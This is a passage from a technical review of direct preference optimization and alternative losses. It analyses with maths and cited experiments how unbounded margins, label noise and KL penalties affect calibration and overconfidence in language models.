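| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 3.93 | 91% | −0.28 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 5.05 | 94% | −1.16 | Severe losses in airline and retail tasks |

The run with the largest margin and the highest accuracy did the most damage. The first two runs differ only in length, and the extra 50 steps reduced the banking score from 0.072 to 0.01, below the model's score of 0.058 without DPO. Tang did not test a full grid of settings, and chose the best configuration using the same 375 tasks that supplied the training pairs, so the gain of 0.017 is probably an overestimate. These limitations are less likely to explain the harm, but the margin grew while the chosen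 responses lost probability, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Tang recommends choosing a checkpoint at which the chosen responses still have a positive implicit reward, but this can't be a general rule. In the summarization experiments, the reference model had already trained on the chosen responses, so they resemble samples from it. Over such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is the negative forward KL, −KL(π_ref‖π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates initially rose as this average fell, and declined only later. A negative chosen reward is more of a warning when the reference has not trained on the chosen responses.

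### Short runs can tolerate wrong labels

Stopping early clearly helps when some labels are wrong, because the maximum-margin direction must give even mislabelled pairs a positive margin. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses what a model learns before it reaches that direction, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

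Their model has two kinds of prompt, whose hidden vectors cluster around two different directions. One token is the right answer for the first kind and another token for the second. Each training label is flipped with probability ε. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−dγ²/[5(2 + γ)]),

where d is the dimension of the vectors, γ measures how tightly they cluster and c is a constant. With d = 512, the exponential factor is about 0.47 when γ = 1/8 but only about 10⁻¹⁵ when γ = 1. The bound holds for noise rates up to

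½ − O([(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N/N)),

which approaches one half as the number of pairs N grows. Setting ε to zero gives the result for clean labels.

Averaging explains why this much label noise does little harm. Early in training, all pairs have nearly the same weight, so the update follows the average of their features. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it without changing its direction. At ε = 0.3, 40% of the signal remains, and with enough pairs this easily exceeds the random error. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC because the behaviour of their losses at large margins hardly matters at this stage.

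Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express or reject a given attitude, with ten runs per setting. As noise increased, accuracy stayed high for a willingness to make "acausal trades", where the model's hidden vectors for the two kinds of statement were far apart. It fell sooner for a desire to remove safety precautions, where the vectors were closer together. These results and the theorem concern only whether the model's ranking is correct. A model could satisfy the bound with margins of 0.1 or of 10, so the bound does not constrain calibration.

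### Calibration in the Qwen3-4B experiment

In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the calibration error of Qwen3-4B fell to 0.117 after DPO, although calibration is where people most expect DPO to do harm. It also fell, to 0.135, after GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct answers. The only evidence against DPO in this experiment is therefore a slight fall in the other measure, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one.

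Nearly all of that fall came from one of the seven tasks, the school maths problems in GSM8K, where the measure dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Without GSM8K, the average went from 0.812 to 0.811. For the maths problems and the trivia questions, the rejected response was an empty string. Such a pair trains the model to prefer an answer to a blank, which it presumably did already, and contains no information about what makes an answer right or wrong. For the classification tasks, and for the yes-or-no questions in which the model judged its own answers, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label.

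The starting model also left little room for DPO to increase its confidence, because it had already been through reinforcement learning. When its answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the top eight, although accuracy in one of them was only 66%. After DPO, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine groups. An experiment that starts from such an overconfident model can't measure how much overconfidence DPO would add to a well-calibrated one.

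Xie and colleagues attribute the much lower calibration error of supervised fine-tuning to its loss, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the data. But with one correct label per question, that loss (the negative log-probability of the label) also has no finite minimum for a flexible model, because it approaches zero only as the probability of every training label approaches 1. Fine-tuning nevertheless made an overconfident model less confident. In the least confident tenth of CommonsenseQA answers, average confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.46, close to the accuracy of 46%. So a loss with its optimum at infinity can still produce good calibration in a run of 1,600 steps. Xie and colleagues report no margins, so their comparison can't show whether margin growth affected the DPO model's confidence.

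### Confident errors after post-training

Huang and colleagues asked five well-calibrated base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 98.6% of them.

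At most 5% of a well-calibrated model's answers at this level of confidence should be wrong. The third column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how each model did.

| Model (base → post-trained) | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
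| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

All five base models pass this test and all five post-trained models fail it. Sampling the answers repeatedly doesn't expose the errors well, since about two thirds of them came back unchanged at a temperature of 0.7.

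Calibration error for Mistral-7B rises steeply after post-training in both the combined and the separate results, but the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The combined results show accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6%, while the separate results for the same two sets of questions show it rising, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Calibration error depends on accuracy, so the two versions can't both be right under the same conditions.

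The prompt format also explains more of the increase in confident errors than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, because post-trained models still made more confident errors than base models when given a plain question without the usual chat formatting. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model. After post-training, it made 1,630 with chat formatting and 864 without it. Removing the formatting therefore eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B, so formatting accounted for most of the increase in two of the three models. Without the formatting, the post-trained models still made four to fourteen times as many confident errors as their base models.

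They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, to see which stage of post-training was responsible. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
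| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

DPO added the largest number of confident errors, but supervised fine-tuning increased them by a larger factor, and reinforcement learning then added more. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning uses DPO's loss. Each stage also used different data, so the table can't separate the effect of a loss from the effect of its examples. A similar comparison for Zephyr, which is based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret because the average wrong answer grew from 3 tokens in the base model to 41 after DPO, which changes what an average over tokens measures.

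### A theorem about unbounded margins

Huang and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem about two responses on a fact that the reference model doesn't know, so it gives both about the same small probability. The DPO loss pushes the gap between the responses wider at every finite value, so they conclude that gradient descent drives the gap to infinity. They also conclude that the difference between the two highest logits at the answer's first token goes to infinity, so the entropy there goes to zero.

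The premise is correct, but the conclusions don't follow from it, because gradient descent updates the parameters using the sum of the gradients from all pairs. This sum can be zero at finite parameter values even though no single term is. This can happen when labels conflict, or when shared parameters stop the model from ranking every pair correctly.

An infinite gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not imply zero entropy, even for a single pair with a unanimous label. Suppose the chosen answer, the rejected answer and a third answer begin with different tokens, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If training reduces the rejected token's probability to zero and divides it equally between the other two, the gap becomes infinite. But the remaining tokens each have a probability of 0.5, so their logits are equal and the entropy is 0.69 nats.

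The argument also doesn't need the assumption about missing knowledge, since the push depends only on β and the log-ratio gap and is just as strong for a fact the model has learned well. The theorem covers pairs in the training data, but the confident errors occurred on questions with almost no overlap with that data. Only an experiment can show whether a push on one set of questions raises confidence on another.

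### Does margin growth cause the overconfidence?

To isolate the effect of margin growth, an experiment has to vary it while keeping the model, the data and the length of training the same. The comparisons of base and post-trained models, and of successive versions of Tülu 3, show that confidence and errors rise together during post-training, but they don't keep those conditions the same. The comparison of DPO, IPO and SLiC does, but it measured summary quality rather than confidence.

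Huang and colleagues' own training runs come closer. Before DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,615 confident errors and had a calibration error of 0.357. After one pass over the 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the results depended on β:

| β | Difference between top two logits | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.61 | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| 0.20 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| 0.10 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 0.377 |
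| 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 0.389 |

The logit difference in this table is measured on the model's answers to the test questions, so it is not the same as the margin m on training pairs. All three outcomes get worse as β falls, as you would expect if moving further from the reference causes overconfidence. But the changes are small. At the common setting of β = 0.1, one pass added 15 confident errors to the existing 1,615.

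Training on the Anthropic pairs produced a much smaller maximum margin than training on UltraFeedback, but more confident errors (1,718 against 1,630). The calibration error was slightly lower, at 0.362. If margin growth on the training pairs were the main cause of confident errors, UltraFeedback should have produced more of them, so the content of the pairs evidently matters too.

The most direct test compares ordinary DPO with a version whose loss stops widening a pair's margin once the margin reaches a ceiling. Both models started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and were trained for ten epochs. The last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy to calibration error. This assumes that the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, in which case its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy.

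| Epoch | Loss | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 0.758 |
| 1 | Capped | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 | 0.755 |
| 5 | DPO | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 | 0.812 |
| 5 | Capped | 47.5% | 1,610 | 0.298 | 0.773 |
| 8 | DPO | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| 8 | Capped | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 | 0.808 |
| 10 | DPO | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 0.839 |
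| 10 | Capped | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 | 0.839 |

After one epoch, the versions with and without the cap were nearly the same, as expected if few pairs had reached it. By the eighth epoch, the cap had prevented about a third of the confident errors and all of the loss in accuracy. This is good evidence that, in a long training run, it is harmful to keep widening the margin on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

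The evidence that unlimited margins cause overconfidence in general is weaker. The capped model's calibration error also rose, by 0.084 compared with 0.128 for ordinary DPO. The cap slowed the rise in average confidence for most of the run, but at the tenth epoch the implied average confidence is the same for both models, and the remaining difference in calibration error equals the difference in accuracy. Something other than unlimited margins must have raised the capped model's confidence. The measurements also need checking, because the paper reports two different calibration errors for DPO after one epoch at β = 0.1, 0.282 in this comparison and 0.377 in the comparison of β values, with 1,630 confident errors in both cases.

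The effect may also depend on the model. Huang and colleagues saw no runaway growth in the logit difference when they trained Qwen3-8B with DPO. On the supervised version of Tülu 3, a second epoch of DPO raised the number of confident errors from 102 to 132, while the capped version raised it only from 91 to 94. The gap after the second epoch is sizeable in relative terms and arose within the range of ordinary training, but it amounts to 38 answers out of 22,267.

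## Losses that aim at a finite gap

Huang and colleagues' cap on the margin is one of several changes to the loss that stop training from widening a pair's gap indefinitely. The table compares these losses on a single pair with a unanimous label. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin m grows, so a positive push widens the margin and a negative one narrows it. ε is the assumed rate of labelling errors, and Δr is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses.

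| Loss | Formula | Push at a large margin | Best margin | Gap h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Positive, shrinking to 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Noise-corrected DPO, ε = 0.1 | −log σ(m) − 0.125m | Positive, levelling off at 0.125 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | Zero | 1 or more | 10 or more |
| Capped DPO, ceiling 3.8 | −log σ(min(m, 3.8)) | Zero | 3.8 or more | 38 or more |
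| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.9 log σ(m) − 0.1 log σ(−m) | Negative, levelling off at −0.1 | 2.2 | 22 |
| IPO | (m − ½)² | Negative, growing with the excess | 0.5 | 5 |
| Reward distillation | (m − Δr)² | Negative, growing with the excess | Δr | 10Δr |

The hinge and capped losses stop increasing a pair's margin once it reaches a set value, but they don't reduce it if training on other pairs raises it further. Label smoothing, IPO and distillation do reduce it. A finite gap can still be very large. A gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 148, and a gap of 22 multiplies them by about 3.6 billion.

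### IPO's fixed target

IPO uses the preference probability instead of its log-odds in the general objective of Azar and colleagues, so Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximizes the probability that people prefer its response to a random one from the policy that generated the data, minus τ times the KL divergence (τ is their symbol for β). This probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward is bounded and the KL penalty can always balance it.

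Let p(y) be the probability that response y beats a random response. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(p(y)/τ) and rescales, so the log-ratio gap is

h = [p(y_w) − p(y_l)]/τ.

Suppose there are two equally likely responses and y_w always beats y_l. A random opponent for y_w is y_w itself half the time, which counts as half a win, and y_l the other half. So p(y_w) = 3/4 and p(y_l) = 1/4, which gives h = 1/(2τ), or 5 at τ = 0.1. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the best policy produces y_w 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 62% of the time at τ = 1.

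In practice nobody knows p(y). Azar and colleagues show that one can use each labelled pair twice instead, once with the winner first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. The loss on a pair is then

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²],

and setting its derivative to zero gives h = 1/(2τ) again. Apart from a constant, this is the squared distance from 1/(2τ). Some papers put the target at m = 1 rather than ½, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their overoptimization experiments. This doubles the gap at the same β.

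In the simulation where DPO became deterministic at every β, IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. But because IPO gives every pair the same target gap, adding a consistent comparison can reduce the gap between two responses. Suppose people prefer a to b and b to c. With τ = 0.1, IPO sets each pair 5 apart, so a and c are 10 apart. Now add the comparison that transitivity implies, a over c. Its target is also 5, and minimizing the total loss over the three pairs leaves a and c only 6.7 apart.

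Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length. At τ = 0.1, comparing only neighbours among n responses gives a total spread of 5(n − 1), while comparing every pair gives 10(n − 1)/n. With ten responses, the spread falls from 45 to 9. They argue that further evidence for a over c should raise confidence in that ranking, but IPO moves the two scores closer together. When they instead added a forward KL penalty to DPO, the extra comparison made almost no difference.

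However, the smaller spread is correct under IPO's own objective. If the three responses are equally likely, a beats a random response with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6, which gives a gap of 6.7. The squared loss matches the objective only when both responses in each pair are random draws, and a dataset of neighbouring pairs violates this condition. The disagreement is about what a gap should measure. In IPO, it measures how much more often one response beats a random alternative than the other does, not how strong the evidence is for ranking one above the other.

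IPO's pull towards a target margin can also keep hard pairs below that target when they share weights with easy pairs. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which gives a hard pair a margin of w and an easy pair a margin of 3w. The hinge loss reaches zero at w = 1, where the margins are 1 and 3. With a target of 0.5 for both pairs, IPO's loss is lowest at w = 0.2, where the margins are 0.2 and 0.6. A larger w would bring the hard pair closer to the target, but the added penalty on the easy pair, which is already above it, would outweigh the gain.

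### Label smoothing and noise correction

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the loss as

(1 − ε)[−log σ(m)] + ε[−log σ(−m)].

This is the average DPO loss on a pair for which a share ε of the votes went the other way. The push is σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at

m = log[(1 − ε)/ε].

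With ε = 0.1 this is log 9, or about 2.2, so the gap is 22 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1. Because the optimum is finite, β again controls its distance from the reference. Above the target, the pull back is at most ε, so label smoothing corrects an excessive margin much more gently than IPO does.

Label smoothing also changes pairs that had a finite optimum already. If 80% of the votes favour one response, smoothing with ε = 0.1 treats the share as 74%, and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Chowdhury and colleagues object to this bias. They propose a loss that subtracts the flipped-label term rather than adding it:

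{(1 − ε)[−log σ(m)] − ε[−log σ(−m)]}/(1 − 2ε).

If random errors flip a share ε of the labels, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. But −log σ(−m) is equal to −log σ(m) + m, so the formula simplifies to

−log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]m.

This loss equals the DPO loss minus a term linear in the margin m. On a unanimous pair, it therefore falls towards minus infinity as the margin grows, while the DPO loss stays above zero. Its push on the margin is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is stronger than DPO's at every margin and never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε). At a margin of 10 with ε = 0.1, it is about 2,750 times as strong as DPO's.

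Under the noise-corrected loss, the margin can diverge even when the recorded votes disagree, because the loss has a finite optimum only if the winning share of the votes is below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and a share of 95%, DPO's best margin is 2.9, but the noise-corrected loss has no finite optimum. Averaged over the label noise, the noise-corrected loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels, which also has no finite minimum for a unanimous pair. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the method's error shrinks as the dataset grows, but they assume bounded parameters, which rules out divergence.

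Yet the noise-corrected loss did best in their experiment. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. The first column of numbers below gives the best margin for a model that learns only what the pairs have in common, so that the labels effectively split 60–40. This column is not from the paper, and for label smoothing it assumes ε = 0.4.

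| Loss | Best margin for a 60–40 vote | Mean sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected DPO | Infinite | 0.99 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Label smoothing | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The scores follow the margins almost exactly, and the difference between IPO and label smoothing is far too small to matter. This suggests that the experiment mostly measured how far each loss moved the policy. A smaller β would have allowed the losses with finite targets to move it further. The score also covers only sentiment, so it wouldn't show other damage from a large gap. DPO on the unflipped labels also scored 0.99.

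### Hinge losses and the shape of the tail

The hinge loss for preference training comes from *SLiC-HF* (2023). Its original form compares the two log-probabilities directly, without a reference policy:

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)).

A separate term keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding it for giving high probability to a target response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version that uses log-ratios to the reference model. TRL, a software library for this kind of training, offers that version as an option.

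When labels conflict, the hinge loss has a single best margin, but that margin reflects only which response won. With δ = 1, a 60% majority and a 95% majority both give a margin of 1. The margin therefore cannot show how strongly people prefer a response, even with many votes.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO, IPO and the hinge loss in one family. Each applies some function f to the margin, and f comes from the long list of losses that statisticians use for two-way classification. Other members of that list give new methods:

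- The exponential loss, e^(−m), keeps pushing, as DPO does.
- The truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − m)², is a smooth relative of the hinge and stops pushing at 1.
- The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², also has its optimum at infinity, but its push fades on pairs that the model ranks very wrongly. This makes it less sensitive to mislabelled pairs.

Tang and colleagues prove that minimizing any of these losses over all policies gives the same policy as fitting a reward with the same f and then maximizing that reward with a KL penalty. Choosing a loss with a finite optimum therefore means choosing a finite reward, which the penalty can balance. They also find that the tail of f determines how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference. This effect depends on the responses in the dataset and generally differs from that of the KL penalty in the original objective.

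In their summarization experiments, choosing β well mattered more than choosing f. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives more reason to prefer some losses over others. It bounds the distance between a trained policy and the best policy for its loss. The bound depends on the excess loss divided by the loss's curvature (its second derivative), and one term grows exponentially with the largest gap.

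The squared loss's curvature is 2 at every margin. The logistic loss's curvature is σ(m)σ(−m), which falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to about 0.00005 at m = 10. Once the margins are large, a DPO loss near its minimum is therefore a poor measure of how close the policy is to its optimum. But the theorem compares each policy with the best policy under the same loss, so it doesn't show that IPO's best policy is better than DPO's.

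Agarwal and colleagues tested the two losses on TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. As training went on, a Gemini model compared the summaries with those of the starting policy. Quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Under DPO, it peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the gains under the squared loss lasted. On the last batch, the average gap was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. The log-probabilities of both responses fell under both losses, but much less under the squared loss.

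The runs in this comparison used β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for the squared loss, so they differ in more than the shape of the loss. But 0.1 was the best of the three values tried for DPO, and the squared loss did about equally well at all three. A difference in training length could explain why this result differs from that of Tang and colleagues, since the tail of a loss has little effect until the margins are large.

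### When a preference really is near-certain

The gap that IPO assigns depends on the vote share q through (2q − 1)/(2τ), which changes very little near the top of the range:

| Share of votes for y_w | DPO's best gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's best gap, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 99.99% | 92 | 5.0 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse a request for help with a poisoning and to comply with it, and everyone prefers the refusal. IPO's best policy at τ = 0.1 still complies about 0.7% of the time. DPO's best policy never complies, which is what the developer wants here. Lowering τ to 0.025 would raise IPO's gap to 20 and reduce compliance to about two in a billion requests. But every other pair with a single label would also get a gap of 20, including pairs where the annotator chose between two equally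 good greetings.

Azar and colleagues consider IPO's insensitivity to extreme preferences an advantage. In one of their examples, response a beats b 99% of the time but usually loses to c and d, while d beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours d and DPO favours a, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. But if the data include every pair equally often, the optimum of the DPO loss also puts d first, because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 75% for d and 50% for a. So the difference must come from how they sampled the pairs or ran the training.

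DPO on single labels cannot distinguish the poisoning from the greetings either, because both gaps are infinite at its optimum. A single label doesn't show whether a preference is near-certain, so a loss needs other information to treat these pairs differently.

### Targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues take the target from a separate reward model. Their distillation loss on a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ is

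(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − βh)²,

where r is the reward model's score and h is the log-ratio gap of y₁ over y₂. With β = 0.1, a score difference of 2 gives a target gap of 20, and a difference of 0.1 gives a target of 1. The pairs need no labels at this stage, and developers can compute all the scores once before training. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the scores are finite and the data cover every possible pair of responses, the best policy is the one that maximizes the reward with the usual KL penalty. IPO is the special case in which the winner always scores 1 and the loser 0.

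The scores are finite only because developers stop or regularize the reward model's training, so distillation depends on how well they do this. An advantage is that they can stop training the reward model and the policy at different times. What the reward model learns from one pair also affects its scores for others. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, a reward model that hasn't memorized them gives both a small score difference, so the policy's target for each is small.

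To test this, Fisch and colleagues created summarization data with a misleading link between length and preference. They trained an "oracle" reward model on TL;DR and used it to relabel all the pairs, so that they knew the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. They trained policies based on the small language model PaLM 2-XS for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about five passes over the data.

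The experiments compared DPO and IPO with several variants. One distils a single reward model, and another adds a forward KL penalty to DPO. An ensemble variant uses the same penalty with five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. For each batch, it distils whichever of the five the policy already matches best.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with only the penalty had no advantage over the distillation methods. Since IPO also has a finite target, these results suggest that setting a suitable target for each pair matters more than making it finite.

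The ensemble succeeded partly because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the misleading feature and built the five reward models to differ in how they treated it. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy tended to match reward models that, like the oracle, favoured long ones. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model brought no gain. A developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading could expect less benefit from an ensemble.

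They also ran the methods on the Anthropic Helpfulness data without adding a bias, using a Gemini model as the judge:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble against starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single reward model against starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
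| Single reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The ensemble performs slightly better than DPO, and the single reward model ties with DPO exactly. So on ordinary data, the lack of a finite optimum did very little harm to a well-tuned DPO run.

### Ceilings and margins that depend on uncertainty

The capped loss of Huang and colleagues sets a ceiling for each prompt without a reward model:

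M_max = 3.8 · exp(−H/log|V|).

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the prompt, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so log|V| is the largest possible entropy. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference is certain and 1.4 when it is completely uncertain. With 32,000 tokens and an entropy of 2, it is 3.1. The ceiling is meant to keep the policy from becoming confident about facts the reference doesn't know. But a request for a poem can also produce high entropy, because there are many good ways to begin one, so the ceiling can be low even when no knowledge is missing.

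DPO's push is only 0.02 at a margin of 3.8, so the cap removes only a weak push on prompts where the reference is confident. Removing it still made a clear difference to the number of confident errors over ten epochs, perhaps because an optimizer such as Adam rescales small gradients. After a single epoch, the cap reduced confident errors by 2% to 11% across four starting models, or by 148 errors in total. Ordinary DPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 62.7% to 61.8%, while the capped version left it unchanged.

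The cap still allows very large gaps. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3.8 means a gap of 38, which multiplies the odds by about 3 × 10¹⁶. The cap therefore does little to keep the policy near the reference on the training pairs, and it probably helps by limiting the side effects of further updates.

Annotators can also supply the missing information by recording how strong each preference is. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that the threshold δ in the hinge loss can vary with the difference in score or rank. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine strength ratings with an estimate of how uncertain the preferences are for each prompt. In the version they develop furthest, the loss is

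−log σ([m − ck]/q),

where k is the strength rating, c is a constant and q is the uncertainty scale, which ranges from 0.5 to 2.

This moves where the push fades, but the loss is still logistic, so it has no finite optimum. If ck = 3 and q = 1, the push at a margin of 3 is 0.5, compared with 0.05 for DPO. At large margins the push shrinks like e^(−m/q), so it lasts longer when q is large. With ck = 3 and a margin of 13, it is about 74 times as strong at q = 2 as at q = 1. A very long run would therefore tend to produce the widest margins on the most uncertain prompts.

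Estimating q is difficult because most prompts have only one pair, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison cannot determine q. They train five preliminary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure each model's margins on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict q from features of the prompt. They caution that the estimated q may reflect the preliminary models' errors as well as real disagreement among annotators.

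Their best method also divides each response's log-ratio by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800, with a reward model as the judge and ties counted as half. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its length-adjusted win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. These gains are much larger than those from distillation on the Helpfulness data, and they come from a loss with no finite optimum. But the method differs from DPO in its strength margins, uncertainty scale and length normalization, so the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty scale contributed.

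## Penalties that tie the policy to the reference

A developer can also leave the loss on the pairs as it is and add a penalty for moving away from the reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already has such a penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), and the log-ratio gap of its best policy on a pair is

h = (r_w − r_l)/β.

Here, unlike in DPO, β controls the size of the final gap. But the gap is finite only if the reward difference is finite. Azar and colleagues point out that this depends on the reward model underfitting its labels.

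### Reverse KL added to the DPO loss

The same penalty works much less well when added to the DPO loss. Suppose there are only two responses, and let p be the policy's probability of y_w. In reinforcement learning, as the gap h widens, the average reward rises at the rate p(1 − p)(r_w − r_l) and the KL divergence rises at the rate p(1 − p)h. Both rates contain the factor p(1 − p) because reinforcement learning averages the reward and the penalty over the policy's own responses. Both therefore shrink as the policy becomes deterministic, and the reward and the penalty balance at h = (r_w − r_l)/β however close p is to 1.

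DPO's push on a pair has no such factor. It stays at βσ(−βh) even when the policy practically never writes the rejected response. If the reference gives both responses a probability of 0.5 and the penalty has weight λ, the gap can settle only where

βσ(−βh) = λh · p(1 − p), with p = σ(h).

At β = 0.1, the push on the left side shrinks like e^(−0.1h), and the pull on the right side shrinks faster, like h·e^(−h). At a gap of h = 20 with λ = 1, the push is 0.012 and the pull is 0.00000004. The reverse KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), its value for a policy that never writes y_l.

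The table gives the results for this two-response example. The last column uses the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead.

| λ | Reverse KL: gap where small steps from the reference stop | Reverse KL: gap with the lowest loss | Forward KL: gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Never stop | Infinite | 29 |
| 0.1 | Never stop | Infinite | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | Infinite | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | Infinite | 0.40 |
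| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Below λ ≈ 0.21, the pull from the reverse KL is always weaker than the push from DPO, so the gap grows without limit. Between 0.21 and about 0.99, gradient descent with small steps stops near the reference, even though the loss is lower at an infinite gap (at λ = 0.5, it is 0.35 there and 0.68 at the stopping point). At λ = 0.5, the push becomes stronger than the pull again once the gap passes 3.8, so a large step or updates from other pairs could move the gap past that point, after which it would keep growing.

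The largest gap at which training can settle under any λ is about 1.6, where the policy writes the chosen response 83% of the time. So in this example a reverse KL penalty either stops training early or doesn't stop it at all, and can't hold the policy at a moderately large gap.

### Forward KL

The forward KL averages over the reference's responses, half of which are y_l in the example. It therefore keeps growing as the policy's probability of y_l falls, and for a large gap h it is about h/2 − log 2. Its pull approaches the constant λ/2. DPO's push eventually falls below any positive constant, so every positive λ gives a finite optimum. This optimum can still be extreme. At a gap of 29, the policy writes the rejected response about once in six trillion attempts.

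This toy example makes the forward KL look more effective than it would be in practice. A reference language model may give a particular long response a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of 0.5, which reduces the pull on that response to λ · 10⁻⁵⁰. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the optimum would be at a gap of about 1,170, which is finite but too large to affect any training run. The penalty might still help indirectly, by preserving the probabilities of typical responses that share parameters with the pair.

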